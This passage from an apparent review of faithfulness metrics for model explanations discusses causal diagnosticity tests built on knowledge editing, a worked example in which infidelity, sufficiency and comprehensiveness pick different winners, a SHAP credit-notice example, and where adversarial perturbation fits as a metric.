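*A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) replaces random explanations with wrong explanations that are a harder test. It studies large language models that explain themselves in writing, so its results don't directly concern word-importance scores, but the design could be useful for those too.

One way to check a faithfulness metric is to edit a model's knowledge in two different ways that lead to the same answer. For example, one version of the model learns that Rihanna is a researcher, and another that she is a lawyer. Asked whether Rihanna is a singer, both should answer no. The explanation "Rihanna is a researcher" is faithful to the first version and unfaithful to the second. Causal diagnosticity is the share of such pairs in which a metric gives the faithful explanation the higher score.

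This removes the weakness that let the adjective-counting metric do well. Each explanation is right for one model and wrong for the other, so a metric whose scores don't depend on the model would pick the right explanation in exactly half the comparisons, provided the tester scores every pair with both models and there are no ties.

Zaman and Srivastava tested seven metrics on four tasks with Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. No metric scored above 0.5 by a statistically significant margin on every task with both models. One metric replaces the model's written reasoning with dots and measures how much the prediction changes. On fact-checking, it scored 0.824 with Qwen and 0.280 with Gemma. The most reliable metric, which paraphrases the reasoning, scored above 0.5 in all eight combinations of task and model, but the margin was statistically significant in only five. Its highest score was 0.609.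 Using larger versions of Qwen, with up to 72 billion parameters, did not consistently improve the scores.

Ties also affected the results here. A metric that truncates the model's reasoning scored 0.030 on fact-checking with Qwen when it recorded only whether the answer changed, and 0.752 when it recorded the change in probability. Recording the change in probability would probably also improve Chan and colleagues' top-word flip, and would make it equivalent to comprehensiveness for a single word.

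The known answers are correct only if the edits worked. Zaman and Srivastava checked this by testing whether the edited model assigned a higher probability to the supposedly faithful explanation than to the other one. It nearly always did on fact-checking, but it did so less than half the time on a task about analogies between cities and countries. A metric's low score on that task may therefore reflect a failed edit rather than a bad metric.

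A researcher could adapt the idea to word importance by training two classifiers to give the same label to the same review, one relying on a planted word at the start and the other on a planted word at the end. A good metric should score each classifier's own explanation higher than the other classifier's.

### Three metrics with three different winners

All these checks assume that there is a single property for the metrics to measure. Shanklin and colleagues question this with a proof that doesn't depend on noisy data or unnatural text. The proof compares comprehensiveness and sufficiency with infidelity, using the imaginary four-feature model introduced earlier, which gives the full input a score of 20.

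Infidelity treats an explanation as a set of numerical predictions. If $\phi$ is the list of importance scores, $I$ a random change subtracted from the input $x$, and $s$ the model's score, then

$$\text{infidelity} = \mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(\phi\cdot I - (s(x) - s(x-I))\big)^2\Big]$$

Infidelity is the average squared difference between the change the explanation predicts and the change that occurs, so lower is better. In the proof, each change removes one feature. The true drops are 12, 3, 2 and 1. An explanation with scores of 2, 4, 3 and 1 is wrong by 10, 1, 1 and 0, which gives an infidelity of (100 + 1 + 1 + 0)/4, or 25.5.

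For the other two metrics, the relevant set is the two features with the highest scores:

| Explanation | Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation scores best on a different metric, and any two of the metrics rank some pair of explanations in opposite orders. The model isn't especially strange, since adding a feature never lowers its score. More careful measurement can't remove the disagreement, because there is no sampling error and we know the model's output for every input the metrics use. The proof shows that such reversals are possible, but not how often they happen with real classifiers.

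Shanklin and colleagues consider three reasons why metrics might disagree. Researchers might have rival ideas of what faithfulness is, or they might measure the same quantity with different errors. Shanklin and colleagues favour a third explanation, that researchers all take faithfulness to mean an accurate account of the model but don't fully specify what that means. An account can be accurate only if it makes a definite claim, and a list of scores, as noted earlier, can be read in several ways. Even a set of top words could mean either that the prediction depends on them or that they are enough to produce it.

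On this view, diagnosticity can't settle which metric to use, because a metric can reliably measure the wrong claim. Ju and colleagues' results also look less alarming. Deletion and replacement produce different winners because they test different changes, and the tester has to say which change matters. But Shanklin and colleagues leave open whether some choices, such as what replaces a removed feature, are part of the claim or a source of measurement error.

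### Choosing a metric by its use

Their main example is credit, where lenders in the United States must tell rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed choosing these reasons with a version of SHAP. This version compares the applicant with a reference profile that the lender would approve, and gives each factor a share of the gap between their scores.

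Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. SHAP splits the joint effect equally, giving the first two factors 2 each, so a notice with room for two reasons lists late payments and enquiries. Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either listed factor. If the figure for credit use was a mistake, the applicant would have no reason to check it.

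A test that changes one factor at a time would choose better here, but it fails in the opposite case, where two factors are bad and either one is enough to cause a penalty. Correcting only one leaves the penalty in place, so the test shows no effect for either factor.

According to Shanklin and colleagues, the purpose of the notice settles some of these choices. The notice should explain why the lender refused this applicant instead of approving them, which favours comparing the applicant with someone near the approval threshold rather than with someone who has an excellent record. The purpose doesn't settle how to divide joint effects. They find reasons on both sides and ask whoever picks a method to defend the choice.

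This seems a sensible way to handle real disagreements about what an explanation claims, but it gives developers some freedom to choose whichever metric favours their method and justify the choice afterwards. They would have less freedom to do this if they stated the use and the metric before running the comparison.

### Where adversarial search fits

Shanklin and colleagues describe a metric by which altered inputs it compares with the original, how it evaluates the model's response to each, and how it combines the results. They rewrite eight existing metrics in this form. One of their conditions forbids the tester from using the model's score to choose the altered inputs. An adversarial search violates this condition because PGD follows the gradient of the score to find the most damaging change.

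The condition is meant to keep the parts of the description separate, not to criticise attacks. Shanklin and colleagues never discuss adversarial search, and none of their eight metrics uses it. The closest metric adds random noise to the top-ranked features and averages the size of the change in the output.

The minimum adversarial perturbation can still fit their description, at least for two classes, because its definition doesn't mention a search. We can compare the text with every possible noise vector $\delta$ on the relevant set $S$, judge each one by whether it flips the label, and keep the best result:

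$$\frac{1}{\epsilon^*_S} = \sup_{\delta}\begin{cases} 1/\|\delta\| & \text{if the label flips} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The attack is then only a way of estimating this quantity, and its failures are measurement errors. The claim being tested is that some small change to these words' embeddings, however unlikely, would reverse the decision. It is still an open question whether anyone needs to know this. It could matter to someone looking for weaknesses in a classifier, but it would be of little use to someone who was refused a loan.

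Stability and adversarial sensitivity don't fit Shanklin and colleagues' description even when rewritten in this way, because they compare the explanations of two texts and the description covers one explanation and the model's outputs.
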